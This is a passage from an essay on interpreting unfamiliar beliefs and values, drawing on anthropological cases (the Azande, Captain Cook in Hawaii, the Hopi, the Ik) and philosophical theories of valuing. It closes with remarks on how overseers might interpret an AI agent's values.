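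Winch could accept much of this, since he also thought some consistency was necessary. Some of Evans-Pritchard's own evidence suggests that this requirement applied to the Azande's beliefs about inheritance. When an examination showed that a dead man had been a witch, his relatives might argue that he was illegitimate and so not one of them. That defence would be pointless unless they agreed that witchcraft in a true kinsman counted against them. Azande also said that a man could inherit witchcraft that stayed "cool" all his life and harmed nobody. They seem to have recognised the unwelcome inference and looked for ways to block it.

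The evidence about the oracle is more mixed. The Azande checked each answer with a second chicken and explained away failures, which they had little reason to do if they consulted the oracle mainly to come to terms with misfortune. But Evans-Pritchard asked them what would happen if someone poisoned a chicken without putting a question to the oracle, or gave more poison to one that had survived. They did not know or care, and thought that only a European would waste good poison on finding out. That would be odd if they regarded the oracle as a kind of laboratory. Lukes's view fits both observations. He thinks that people everywhere try to understand and control their surroundings, but that the Azande did not separate this from other activities, such as coping with misfortune.

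When Geschiere reread Evans-Pritchard's book decades later, he was surprised by how orderly its "explanatory system" seemed beside the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. He notes that anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's time wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures had a coherence of their own. Some of the coherence in the book may therefore reflect what Evans-Pritchard hoped to find.

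### Gellner's "bobility"

Gellner (1970), in *Concepts and society*, first published in 1962, warned that this hope could mislead an interpreter. He imagined a society in which people use the word "boble" both for anyone who shows certain virtues and for anyone who holds certain positions, however badly they behave. A charitable anthropologist who noticed the inconsistency might decide that the word had two separate meanings. Gellner thought this would hide how the word works in that society. Because people do not separate the two uses, the powerful gain the prestige of the virtues without having to practise them, and the virtues become more attractive because people associate them with power.

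Gellner's real example was a group of holy men who settled disputes among Berber tribes in Morocco. The tribespeople believed that God chose these men, but Gellner argued that the tribespeople chose them, by treating them as if God had. The holy men also had to be both prosperous and generous without regard to cost, but anyone who was truly that generous would soon have been poor.

Zande witchcraft beliefs may also have served the powerful. According to Evans-Pritchard, people did not accuse members of the ruling families of witchcraft, and the verdict of a prince's oracle was final in disputes. An interpreter who sees these beliefs only as a shared response to misfortune might never ask who is safe from accusation.

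Evidence can help distinguish real confusion from a harmless double meaning. English speakers use "bank" for both the side of a river and a place to keep money without confusing the two. If "boble" has two unrelated meanings, people should likewise be able to call an official boble and think no better of his character. If they keep excusing his cowardice because he is boble, Gellner's interpretation is more plausible.

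Asad (1986), in *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*, questions Gellner's authority to make such judgements. Gellner claimed to know what the Berbers' beliefs really meant, even if the Berbers would have disagreed. Asad compares this to a psychoanalyst's authority over a patient, and adds that the people an anthropologist writes about usually can't challenge the account. He rejects the view that an anthropologist must be translator and critic at once. His objection is a good reason to demand strong evidence before calling a people's concepts incoherent, but it does not show that concepts are never incoherent.

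### Was Cook a god to the Hawaiians?

Cook first reached the Hawaiian islands in early 1778. He came back late that year during the Makahiki festival, when the god Lono returned from a distant land, Kahiki, to renew the earth. Priests carried Lono's image clockwise around the island of Hawaii, and the festival ended with a mock battle in which the king, who embodied the god Ku, reaffirmed his rule. Cook's two ships also sailed clockwise around the island before anchoring in Kealakekua Bay. There, priests wrapped Cook in cloth, held out his arms and fed him pig. He left after the festival, but a mast failed and he returned on 11 February 1779 to a hostile reception. Islanders stole a boat, Cook went ashore to take the king hostage, and a crowd killed him.

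The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians saw Cook as a form of the god Lono. He cited the season when Cook arrived, the route he took, the rites in which priests posed him like Lono's image, and what Hawaiians said about him from 1779 into the 1830s. Sahlins thought that Cook seemed to challenge the king's rule by returning out of season, and that his death was a sequel to Lono's festival.

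Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist, rejected this account in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He argued that all human beings have "practical rationality", the ability to reflect on a problem and judge it by practical criteria. The Hawaiians could see that Cook did not look Polynesian or speak their language. They knew he came from "Britannee", and his great ships were nothing like the tiny canoe they floated for Lono. Obeyesekere thought they had made Cook a chief with the name Lono, probably because their king wanted Cook's help in a war against the island of Maui. In his view, Europeans had imagined that other peoples took them for gods, and missionaries later passed this myth on to the Hawaiians.

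Each man accused the other of imposing European ideas on Hawaiians. Obeyesekere accused Sahlins of continuing an imperial myth of irrational natives. Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that Obeyesekere had replaced Hawaiian ideas with Western common sense, which takes nature to be purely material. Hawaiians believed that their gods came from beyond the horizon, so Cook's foreign origin would not have stopped them from taking him for a god.

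The dispute is about what the Hawaiians believed, but it also affects how we interpret what they wanted. The pigs they gave Cook were partly a way of obliging him to fight for them if Obeyesekere is right, and offerings to a god if Sahlins is.

### What the journals show

Three Danish scholars argued in 1988 that the Makahiki took the form Sahlins described only years after Cook's visit, which would have made Sahlins wrong. Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, disputed their reading of the historical evidence. Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, reports that Sahlins produced so much documentation that their suggestion was largely abandoned.

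Obeyesekere's theory can also be tested. If British sailors readily imagined that islanders worshipped them, they should have described Cook as a god elsewhere in Polynesia, but both sides agree that they did not. Obeyesekere explained that Hawaii was the only place where people prostrated themselves before Cook and called him Lono. Borofsky replies that people on Kauai, another of the Hawaiian islands, had already prostrated themselves before Cook in early 1778, and the British did not report that anyone there took him for a god. Obeyesekere could still argue that the sailors drew the wrong conclusion from the name Lono, but then the story would have come partly from what the Hawaiians did, not just from a European habit of mind.

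Obeyesekere cites the earlier explorers Jacques Cartier, Francis Drake and John Smith, who all claimed that people in North America had taken Europeans for gods. Borofsky accepts that such stories were common among Renaissance explorers, but finds no convincing example from the Pacific in Cook's time except the Hawaiian one.

The conduct of Lono's priests supports Sahlins. They walked ahead of Cook, announced "Orono" and ordered people to prostrate themselves. They kept supporting the British after Cook returned, and gave back part of his body after he died. David Samwell, a surgeon on the voyage, wrote that Hawaiians thought the title the priests gave Cook carried "something of divinity". Herb Kawainui Kane, a Hawaiian artist who commented on Borofsky's article, doubts that the priests could have given so much food without the king's permission, and thinks the king wanted an ally. Borofsky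 doubts that the priests were simply following the king's orders, since the British noticed that they were much more generous than the warrior chiefs.

Other details are harder for Sahlins to explain. Only commoners prostrated themselves before Cook, while chiefs treated him more like an equal. The priests often wrapped him in red cloth, but the cloth on Lono's festival image was white. James King, one of Cook's officers, learned that "Orono" could mean either an invisible being or a person of high rank, and a priest named Omiah also had the title. Obeyesekere suggested that the crowds may have been bowing mainly to Omiah, but a contributor to a *Book Review Forum* on his book points out that the journal he cites suggests the reverse.

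Borofsky read 29 reviews of Obeyesekere's book, most of them favourable, and found that few mentioned its inconsistent use of sources. For example, Obeyesekere doubts the reliability of John Rickman, one of Cook's men, but relies on him a few pages later. Borofsky suspects that many reviewers took the argument on trust because it suited current academic opinion. Obeyesekere replied that a poor witness to Hawaiian behaviour can still be a good witness to British behaviour. He also pointed out that all the written evidence from the time of the visit is British, which limits what anyone can establish about Hawaiian beliefs.

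### Gods, chiefs and commoners

Part of the disagreement comes from translating the Hawaiian word *akua* as "god", which is partly why it sounds absurd in English to say that the Hawaiians mistook a sea captain for a god. Kane explains that an *akua* was an immensely powerful being within nature, and could be an invisible spirit or a living person. He compares Cook to the pope, whom some Catholics may regard as a manifestation of Christ without believing that he is Christ. Valerio Valeri, a specialist on Hawaiian religion, saw no necessary contradiction between Lono the chief and Lono the god.

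Hawaiians probably didn't all think the same about Cook, either. Borofsky concludes that priests and chiefs disagreed about his status, and that the priests had the most influence during the festival. Sahlins himself wrote that, whatever ordinary people thought, those in power could make them bring offerings. Commoners may have prostrated themselves because they believed Cook was Lono or because a priest had ordered them to. As Gellner would have warned, what looks like one coherent Hawaiian belief may be the one the priests could enforce.

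Lukes prefers Sahlins's method to Obeyesekere's. Sahlins interpreted each event in light of the whole culture, so he could discover that Hawaiians believed something very strange to a European. Obeyesekere kept arguing that such beliefs were implausible, which made him unlikely to find any. But Lukes rejects Sahlins's view that different cultures have different rationalities. Nothing in Sahlins's evidence shows that Hawaiians couldn't draw inferences or recognise Cook as a man, and Sahlins sometimes said that they could.

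In 1982, Lukes endorsed Davidson's and Grandy's principles as a guide for anthropologists. By 2000 he had changed his mind, and credited Obeyesekere with convincing him. His criticism of Obeyesekere applies better to Davidson's principle than to Grandy's. An interpreter who imagines growing up with a god who returns from across the sea every year can understand why Cook might have seemed to be that god, even though she does not believe it herself.

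## The Hopi and the Ik: reports of a different morality, or of none

The disputes about the Azande and Captain Cook are mostly about what people believed. Other observers have reported people whose values differed from the observers' own, or who had hardly any values. In 1954, the American philosopher Richard Brandt concluded that the Hopi of Arizona disagreed with his society about hurting animals, and that no difference in factual belief explained the disagreement. Philosophers still argue about his conclusion. In 1972, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik of Uganda as a people who had lost nearly all concern for one another, but later researchers went back to the Ik and rejected that description.

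### One act with two meanings

Two societies may have the same values even when one condemns what the other permits. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that people judge an act by what it means in its situation, so anyone who claims that two societies value the same act differently must show that it means the same to both.

Duncker's example was lending money at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as usury and people today accept. According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker pointed out that early borrowers usually needed the money to live, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their need. Under capitalism, borrowers often invest the money for profit, and it seems fair for the lender to take a share. People in both periods could agree that exploiting the needy is wrong and that sharing a profit is fair. Duncker suggested that,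 in general, people's values might differ only where the meanings of their acts differ. In *Diversity and Invariance in Human Social Action*, Zinken and Costall (2019) apply his idea to research on language and argue that the culturally specific parts of a practice are meaningful only because other parts do not vary.

Duncker's suggestion becomes true by definition if the meaning of an act includes how good or bad it seems, because then no two people could give an act the same meaning but value it differently. Ragsdale asked people to rank a list of values and say what each one meant to them. Those who ranked equality first described something very different from those who ranked it last, but people who dislike equality may describe it unfavourably because they dislike it. Ragsdale also traces disputes over abortion to different beliefs about whether a fetus is fully human. Two people who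 agree on every biological fact can still disagree about that, and their disagreement seems to be partly moral. Duncker's suggestion is testable only if "meaning" is limited to things people can believe without already taking a moral view, such as whether a borrower is starving or an animal feels pain.

The philosopher Velleman argues that communities construct different sets of things a person can do. In a society without loans, for instance, nobody can charge interest, so its members have no practice of their own to compare with a banker's. This difference matters less for acts that people can perform anywhere, such as hurting an animal.

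### Captured birds

Brandt's book *Hopi Ethics* describes how Hopi children caught birds and kept them as pets. They tied the birds to strings and played with them roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. One Hopi told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected.

Brandt then looked for a belief that would make this treatment seem harmless to people who cared about animals as much as his readers did. The Hopi did not think that birds were insensitive to pain, and Brandt found no belief that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering. He concluded that the disagreement was basic, meaning that it would remain even if both sides believed the same things about the act.

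The Hopi could disagree with Brandt about the treatment of birds and still agree with him about much else, and he did not claim that their morality was wholly foreign. Davidson's principle of charity allows this sort of local difference.

Brandt's evidence does not show exactly what the difference was. If nobody objected to the play, the Hopi may have given a bird's pain no weight, or some weight but not enough to justify interfering with children. He could have distinguished these possibilities by asking whether adults would stop a child who hurt a bird for no reason, or who treated a dog the same way. If they would, both societies gave an animal's pain some weight but differed in how much.

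### Can fieldwork show a basic disagreement?

Moody-Adams (1997), in *Fieldwork in familiar places*, argues that fieldwork like Brandt's cannot establish a basic disagreement. An observer would have to rule out every difference in belief that might lead the two sides to understand the act differently. No list of questions is long enough to do that, and people can't always state the beliefs that affect how they see a situation. Hopi adults might have thought, for example, that rough play with birds taught children something they would need later. If they did, and Brandt never asked about it, he would have mistaken a difference in belief for a difference in values.

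Moody-Adams also objects to treating a culture as if it had a single opinion. People in every society argue about its practices, so an observer who reports what "the Hopi" think has already decided whose views count. The same is true of an observer who reports what Americans think. Many Americans of Brandt's time hunted for sport or enjoyed rodeos, and some of them might have watched the children without concern.

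Moody-Adams's objection about hidden beliefs gives us a reason to suspend judgement about the Hopi, but no reason to think that they shared Brandt's values. If nobody can tell whether two people understand an act in the same way, nobody can tell whether they agree about it either. The objection also sets a standard that no empirical claim could meet, since researchers can never rule out every other explanation of what they observe.

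Brandt's failure to find a difference in belief that explains the Hopi attitude is evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely his questions were to reveal one. Suppose a reader is initially 80 per cent confident that such a difference exists, and thinks the questions had a 70 per cent chance of revealing it if it did. Out of 100 such cases, Brandt would miss a real difference in 24 and correctly find none in 20. After learning that he found nothing, the reader should be about 55 per cent confident that a difference exists, because it does in 24 of those 44 cases. If the questions had only a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, the figure would be 76 per cent.

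Some of the Hopi whom Brandt quotes were puzzled by his questions and said they were hard. People who have never had to explain why they tolerate something may make up an answer on the spot, or leave out what seems too obvious to mention. This makes the lower estimate more plausible. Brandt's work somewhat supports the view that the disagreement was basic, but a reader who began with serious doubts could reasonably keep them.

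### The Ik in a famine

Turnbull did fieldwork among the Ik between 1964 and 1967, and published *The Mountain People* in 1972. He described them as "the loveless people" and as unfriendly, uncharitable and mean. According to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, he reported that people left young children to starve and snatched food from the elderly. He thought the Ik had adapted to scarcity by developing a culture of selfishness. He found this culture so repugnant that he proposed to destroy it by having the Ik "rounded up in something approaching a military operation" and moved to distant parts of Uganda, in groups of about ten formed without regard to kinship. The Ik language would disappear along with the culture.

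The book reached a wide audience. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, the anthropologist Margaret Mead praised it, and Richard Dawkins cited the "utter selfishness" of the Ik as an example of how much human cultures differ. Anthropologists were generally more sceptical than the public, but few went to check, partly because the area was remote and often dangerous.

The linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik in February and March 1983 and published his criticisms of Turnbull's account in 1985. He reported that Turnbull knew little of the Ik language and that some of Turnbull's main informants were not Ik. What Heine saw differed so much from Turnbull's account that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". The Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic only two years before Heine's visit, so they had not had decades of plenty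 in which to recover.

In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020), Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have described many events accurately. But 1965 and 1966 were years of drought and severe famine, when several children and elders he knew died. Following the anthropologist Robert Dirks, they argue that the Ik were too exhausted to cooperate. They compare the case to the Irish famine of the 1840s, when some people ate human flesh, though nobody concludes from this that Irish culture is cannibalistic.

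If the Ik had learned to be selfish as part of their culture, as Turnbull thought, their children should have learned it too. But if famine had kept them from helping one another, they should have started again once they had enough to eat.

### How much the Ik gave away

Cathryn Townsend lived among the Ik for most of 2016 and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothes and money throughout the year. The Ik told her they were expected to share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. Many also believed in earth spirits that bring misfortune to people who refuse to share. One Ik community had permanently taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raided Ik villages.

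Townsend and her colleagues tested this impression with a dictator game, in which a player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous person. They recruited 120 adults from 18 villages. Each player received twenty coins worth 2,000 Ugandan shillings in total, about a day's wage, and divided them on a clipboard. There were four versions of the game, with 30 players in each:

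- In the plain version, the recipient was simply another member of the community.
- In another, the recipient was someone in need, who might be "old and hungry".
- In another, the researchers first asked whether the earth spirits troubled people who did not share and rewarded those who did.
- The last version combined the needy recipient with the questions about spirits.

In the plain version, the Ik gave away 23 per cent of the money on average. Townsend and colleagues compared this with 17 studies of similar games in other societies, where the average was 35 per cent. From the spread of those results, they calculated that a further study should find an average between 19 and 52 per cent, so the Ik were within the expected range. Players gave significantly more in the version that combined the needy recipient and the spirits than in the plain one, but neither made a significant difference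 alone.

Across all four versions of the game, the Ik gave about 30 per cent on average, but the most common gift was nothing. This put them closer to the bottom of the expected range than to the middle, though the range was wide enough to include very different societies. The researchers recruited whoever was in the village when Townsend visited, so the players may not have been typical. The average player was 34, and so was born well after Turnbull left. The results don't show that the Ik are unusually generous, but they are hard to reconcile with a culture in which people care only for themselves.

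A lower score would not have proved Turnbull right, because people may behave differently in the game than in everyday life. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa give relatively little in dictator games but share constantly outside them. Townsend and colleagues note that secret gifts of cash are just as foreign to the Ik, who normally share goods openly with people they know. The case against Turnbull therefore depends on both the games and what Heine and Townsend saw.

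The experiments also can't show why people gave. Of the 60 players asked about spirits, 46 said that spirits caused trouble for people who did not share. Some of them may have given money because they cared about the recipient, and others to protect themselves. Either motive is consistent with a rule in favour of sharing, and Turnbull's account leaves little room for such a rule.

### Sixty societies

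Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral differences on a much larger scale. They think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. To test this, they used an archive of ethnographies that specialists had indexed by subject, paragraph by paragraph. They chose 60 societies from around the world, each documented in at least 1,200 pages and studied by at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language and had stayed for more than a year.

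The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. For each paragraph, they recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable.

| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable judgement | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
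| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |

The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk favoured respect for property.

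The researchers found a favourable judgement for 264 of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour, and no clear judgement for the other 156, so the total of 961 doesn't mean that all 60 societies approved of all seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues reasonably attribute many of these gaps to ethnographers not recording the relevant opinions, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values. Still, the evidence is much stronger for some behaviours than for others. Even if a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, nine societies chosen at random would all approve of it about 8 per cent of the time.

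### Did the categories create the agreement?

Curry and colleagues decided what to look for before they read the paragraphs, so some of the agreement could come from their own categories. They counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, but those may be an ethnographer's words for a practice that local people would describe differently. "Brave" and "respectful" are words of praise in English, so an ethnographer who saw people condemn a man for facing danger would probably report that they thought him reckless, and the coders would not count this as disapproval of bravery. The indexing may have had a similar effect. If Cooper was right that we call a code a morality only when it resembles our own, the specialists would have been less likely to file a very strange code under ethics.

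The theory also allows for people condemning cooperative behaviour, but only when it prevents some larger form of cooperation. The researchers explained the thief in Chuuk by saying that respect for a show of dominance had outweighed respect for property. If they can explain every unfavourable judgement like this, it is unclear what would count against the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this worry in a comment published with the survey, asking whether anarchists who reject deference to superiors would refute the theory. The researchers replied that such people might be outliers.

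But the categories did not guarantee the result, because they determined only which behaviours the coders looked for. A paragraph saying that people despised those who returned favours would have counted as unfavourable. One of the three coders did not know what the researchers expected to find. This coder often disagreed with the other two about whether a paragraph was relevant, especially when it concerned dividing resources, but never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval. The survey is therefore good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit, particularly for concrete acts such as helping a relative or repaying a debt.

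It is weaker evidence that people have the same values, because Curry and colleagues did not measure how strongly people held each value or which one prevailed when two conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge while others preferred to keep the peace. If a value system is a set of priorities, two societies could agree on all seven behaviours and still have quite different value systems.

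The seven categories also leave out much of what people moralise about. Bloom mentioned sex and the treatment of the dead. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the example of the Indian rule against killing cows, which they thought had nothing to do with cooperation. The researchers replied that many sexual rules may turn out to serve cooperation, but agreed that this remained to be shown. The Hopi were among the 60 societies, and the survey records that they approved of five of the seven behaviours. None of the seven concerns cruelty to animals, so the survey could not have detected the disagreement that Brandt reported.

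### Why some reports lasted

Turnbull's report failed less for lack of time than for lack of language. He worked among the Ik over three years, but was corrected after two months by Heine, a linguist who could tell who was Ik and what they were saying. Townsend relied on an interpreter for her interviews, but she could see people sharing food herself, and the players in her games answered by moving coins.

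The famine was a more serious problem for Turnbull. Values guide people's choices across many situations, but he saw the Ik mainly in extreme hunger, when people who loved their families might have behaved much like people who did not. Telling them apart required seeing the Ik when they had food to spare, as Heine and Townsend did. If they had found families still abandoning children and refusing to share after good harvests, Turnbull's explanation would have looked much stronger.

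Turnbull also claimed far more than Brandt did. He claimed that the Ik had almost no morality, which a few well-documented customs of sharing are enough to refute. Brandt claimed only that the Hopi differed from his own society about one kind of act. Brandt also named beliefs that would have explained the difference away, and asked the Hopi whether they held them. Critics can therefore identify what is missing from his inquiry, and anyone who suspects another hidden belief can ask about it.

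## What separates a value from an urge, a habit or a rule

Townsend could see that the Ik shared their food, but some of them may have done so only because they feared the earth spirits. Regular conduct can come from a value, but it can also come from an urge, a habit or a rule. An urge inclines someone to act regardless of what they think of the act. A habit can outlast any purpose it once had. People may follow a rule because someone enforces it, without caring about what it protects. An interpreter who suspects that a strange pattern of conduct comes from alien values needs to know how a value differs from all of these.

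Some philosophers distinguish values from urges, habits and rules by what people value. They think people can't value just anything, because a value must have a point that others can understand. Others set no limit on what people can value, but think a value must play a certain part in how someone thinks and acts.

### Mud and hand-clasping

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he replies that he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in the mud, perhaps a symbol or a source of delight. Anscombe thought that if he saw nothing good in it, we could not understand him as wanting it.

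*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's condition that people must see what they want "under the aspect of some good", and that this good must "really be one of the many forms of good". A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism meets this condition. He is probably wrong about mud, but health is a real good, and nobody needs to ask why he wants it.

Philippa Foot argued for a similar limit on moral views in "Moral Beliefs" (1959). Her opponents thought that the attitude behind a judgement makes it moral, whatever the judgement is about. She replied by comparing moral judgement with pride, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains. Someone proud of winning a prize for the best pumpkin can't intelligibly stay proud after learning that another person's pumpkin won. People also can't intelligibly be proud of laying one hand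 over the other three times in an hour, unless something like a stroke has made this difficult. Foot then imagined a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing it. She held that this could not be a moral view unless he connected the clasping with human good or harm.

By Anscombe's condition, the greenhouse agent wants like colours kept apart only if it sees something good in the arrangement, such as order or beauty. Foot's condition implies only that the agent's view about pots isn't a moral one. A stamp collector can devote his life to stamps without having any moral views about them, so an aim can fail Foot's condition and still be a value.

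Midgley's *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* describes the dispute that followed Foot's earlier objection to R. M. Hare's claim that people's moral principles are simply the universal principles they act on. Foot's counterexample was a rule against treading on the lines between paving stones, which would not be a moral principle even if someone always kept it and expected others to do the same. G. J. Warnock then listed four possible marks of a moral view: the special feelings that surround it, its importance in someone's life, their readiness to apply it to everybody, and its concern with human happiness or needs. He thought the last mark explained the others, since people revere a principle, live by it and demand it of others because they believe it deeply affects human happiness. Without that belief, he said, the other marks might be signs of an obsession, a compulsion or a taboo.

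Hare answered that philosophers could define morality by its content if they liked, but people who cared deeply about how to live might then say that they didn't make moral judgements. Midgley thinks both men oversimplified. She thinks "moral" mainly marks a kind of seriousness, and that human happiness belongs to morality because it matters so much. But she still expects some limit on what people can take seriously in this way.

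### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare told a story about a missionary who lands among cannibals with a book that gives their word for "good". The cannibals apply the word to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The missionary wants to apply it to the meek, who collect none. If the word meant "collects many scalps", he would be making an obvious factual mistake whenever he called a meek person good. Hare thought that the missionary and the cannibals would instead be disagreeing about what sort of person to admire. Their word means "good" because they use it to commend people and guide choices.

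The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the theory behind the story. A statement has descriptive meaning to the extent that factual conditions determine when it is correct. It has prescriptive meaning if it entails an imperative, either alone or together with some facts. Someone who says "This is a good knife" to a person choosing a knife is telling them to choose it. Where everyone agrees that knives should be sharp, the speaker is also telling them that this one is sharp.

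Suppose the greenhouse agent uses the word "zib" for every layout that keeps like colours apart, and always chooses a zib layout. "Zib" could mean "good" or "with like colours apart". Even if the staff see no point in keeping like colours apart, they could find out which it means by persuading the agent to sort by height instead. If the agent starts calling the height-sorted layouts "zib", the word probably means "good". If it chooses those layouts but says they aren't zib, the word describes an arrangement of colours.

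Hare held that someone who sincerely thinks they ought to do something has an overriding desire to do it. But smokers often keep smoking even though they think they ought to stop. Hare first replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense, and later accepted that what goes wrong varies from case to case. An interpreter who ignored the ways people can fail to act on their judgement would conclude that every smoker values smoking more than health.

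### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a story like Hare's to argue against the theory that the causes of a moral word's use determine what it refers to. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes a version of the theory on which "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. Suppose this property is maximising happiness on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, which is otherwise very similar, it is conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The theory implies that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth mean different things by "right" and talk past each other. Horgan and Timmons thought the two peoples would disagree about what is right.

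Critics have questioned this intuition. Janice Dowell argues that ordinary speakers can't reliably judge whether they would disagree with speakers of an imaginary language. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the example leaves out too much detail and stops being convincing when someone fills it in. He also suggests that the two peoples could mean different things by their moral words and still disagree about what to do, all things considered.

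Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids the question of disagreement by using a single speaker. An astronaut wakes in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and the astronaut says it would be wrong. The nurse explains that the astronaut comes from a planet where total happiness regulates everyone's moral concepts, and that the crash must have scrambled the astronaut's judgement. If causal regulation determined what "wrong" applied to, the astronaut should now accept that pushing the man is right. Sinhababu thinks the astronaut would have no reason to. By contrast, someone who learned that a different chemical had always regulated their community's word "water" would accept that water was that chemical.

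Suppose the greenhouse agent's simulator rewarded unshaded plants, and this led the agent to call layouts with separated colours "good". On a causal theory, its word may refer to layouts without shade, in which case the agent has a familiar standard but false beliefs about which layouts meet it. On Hare's theory, the agent is commending separated colours, whatever caused it to start doing so. If Sinhababu is right, the staff can't learn what the agent counts as good just by tracing its words back to the reward. But his astronaut already has firm moral convictions to set against the nurse's report, and the agent may have nothing comparable.

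### Ought and ought*

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) generalises the problem. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) restates it in terms of normative role, which is whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from the use of other words. Suppose another community has a concept, ought*, with the same normative role as our "ought" but applying to different actions. They know what they ought* to do just as well as we know what we ought to do. Each community may find the other's conduct abhorrent.

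We could say that people ought to follow "ought" and not "ought*", but the other community could say that people ought* to follow "ought*". If we call our concept privileged, they can call theirs privileged*. If we define "privileged" in purely factual terms, we still haven't said why anyone should be guided by the privileged concept. Eklund presents this as a problem for people who think that reality itself favours some actions over others. He suspects there may be no further question about which concept to use.

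One response is that a concept's normative role determines what it applies to. On this view, the other community's word applies to the same actions as "ought", and the community is wrong about which actions those are. An overseer doesn't have to decide between these views to recognise that the community has values or to predict what it will do.

Eklund also considers a community whose evaluative concepts have no straightforward counterparts among ours. This case is harder for an interpreter, because she could search the community's language for a word that works like "good" or "ought", find none, and wrongly conclude that its members value nothing.

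### The Pebblesorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. A leader called Biko declared that heaps of 91 were correct, and his followers built many of them. Centuries later, people came to think he was wrong and scattered the heaps, though they regretted losing a few that were great works of art. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 and a heap of 19 side by side.

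A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, which the reader can work out but the Pebblesorters can't. The philosopher's display was a good argument because 19 × 103 = 1,957. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. An outsider can see that the Pebblesorters have become better at telling which numbers are prime, though some sceptics among them say that opinions about heaps have only drifted at random.

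An outsider could therefore predict the Pebblesorters' verdicts, and even correct them, without seeing any point in prime heaps. If Anscombe asked what was good about such a heap, they could only answer that it was correct. But the Pebblesorters make sacrifices for correct heaps, argue about them and change their minds for good reasons. An interpreter who didn't call this valuing would need another word for it, and would use that word much as people use "value".

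A defender of content limits could reply that the story is persuasive only because Yudkowsky gave the Pebblesorters human reactions, such as regret and a love of art. Perhaps no real creature could have those reactions to heaps of pebbles. That may be so, but on this reply we recognise a value by the reactions, and whether any creature has them about pebbles is an empirical question. Content limits are more useful as a reason for caution, much like Lewis's rule against contrived desires. If nobody can see the point of an agent's apparent aim, the interpreter should look harder for signs that it is only a compulsion.

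### Wanting without valuing

Warren Quinn, in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news or to break the silence, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, because he would also need to see something good in doing so. A measure of goal-directedness based on prediction alone would still give him a high score. Philippa Foot drew a similar contrast, writing that animals go for good things that they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*).

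Harry Frankfurt looked for the difference in people's attitudes to their own desires. In a 1971 paper, he described one drug addict who wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act, and another who has the same craving and is glad of it. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, and he counted animals and very young children among them.

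Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, and that there is no special reason to think it represents what a person cares about. He thought people value what they judge to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without thinking this would be good in any way.

People can also judge something good without valuing it. Many think chess is worth playing but have no interest in it. Samuel Scheffler therefore argued in "Valuing" (2010) that someone who values a thing believes it is good or worthy, is susceptible to various emotions about it, considers those emotions appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons for action. This account fits human valuing well, but it excludes anything without emotions, however firmly its priorities guide it. Overseers who want to predict an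 AI's behavior have little reason to adopt the emotional requirement.

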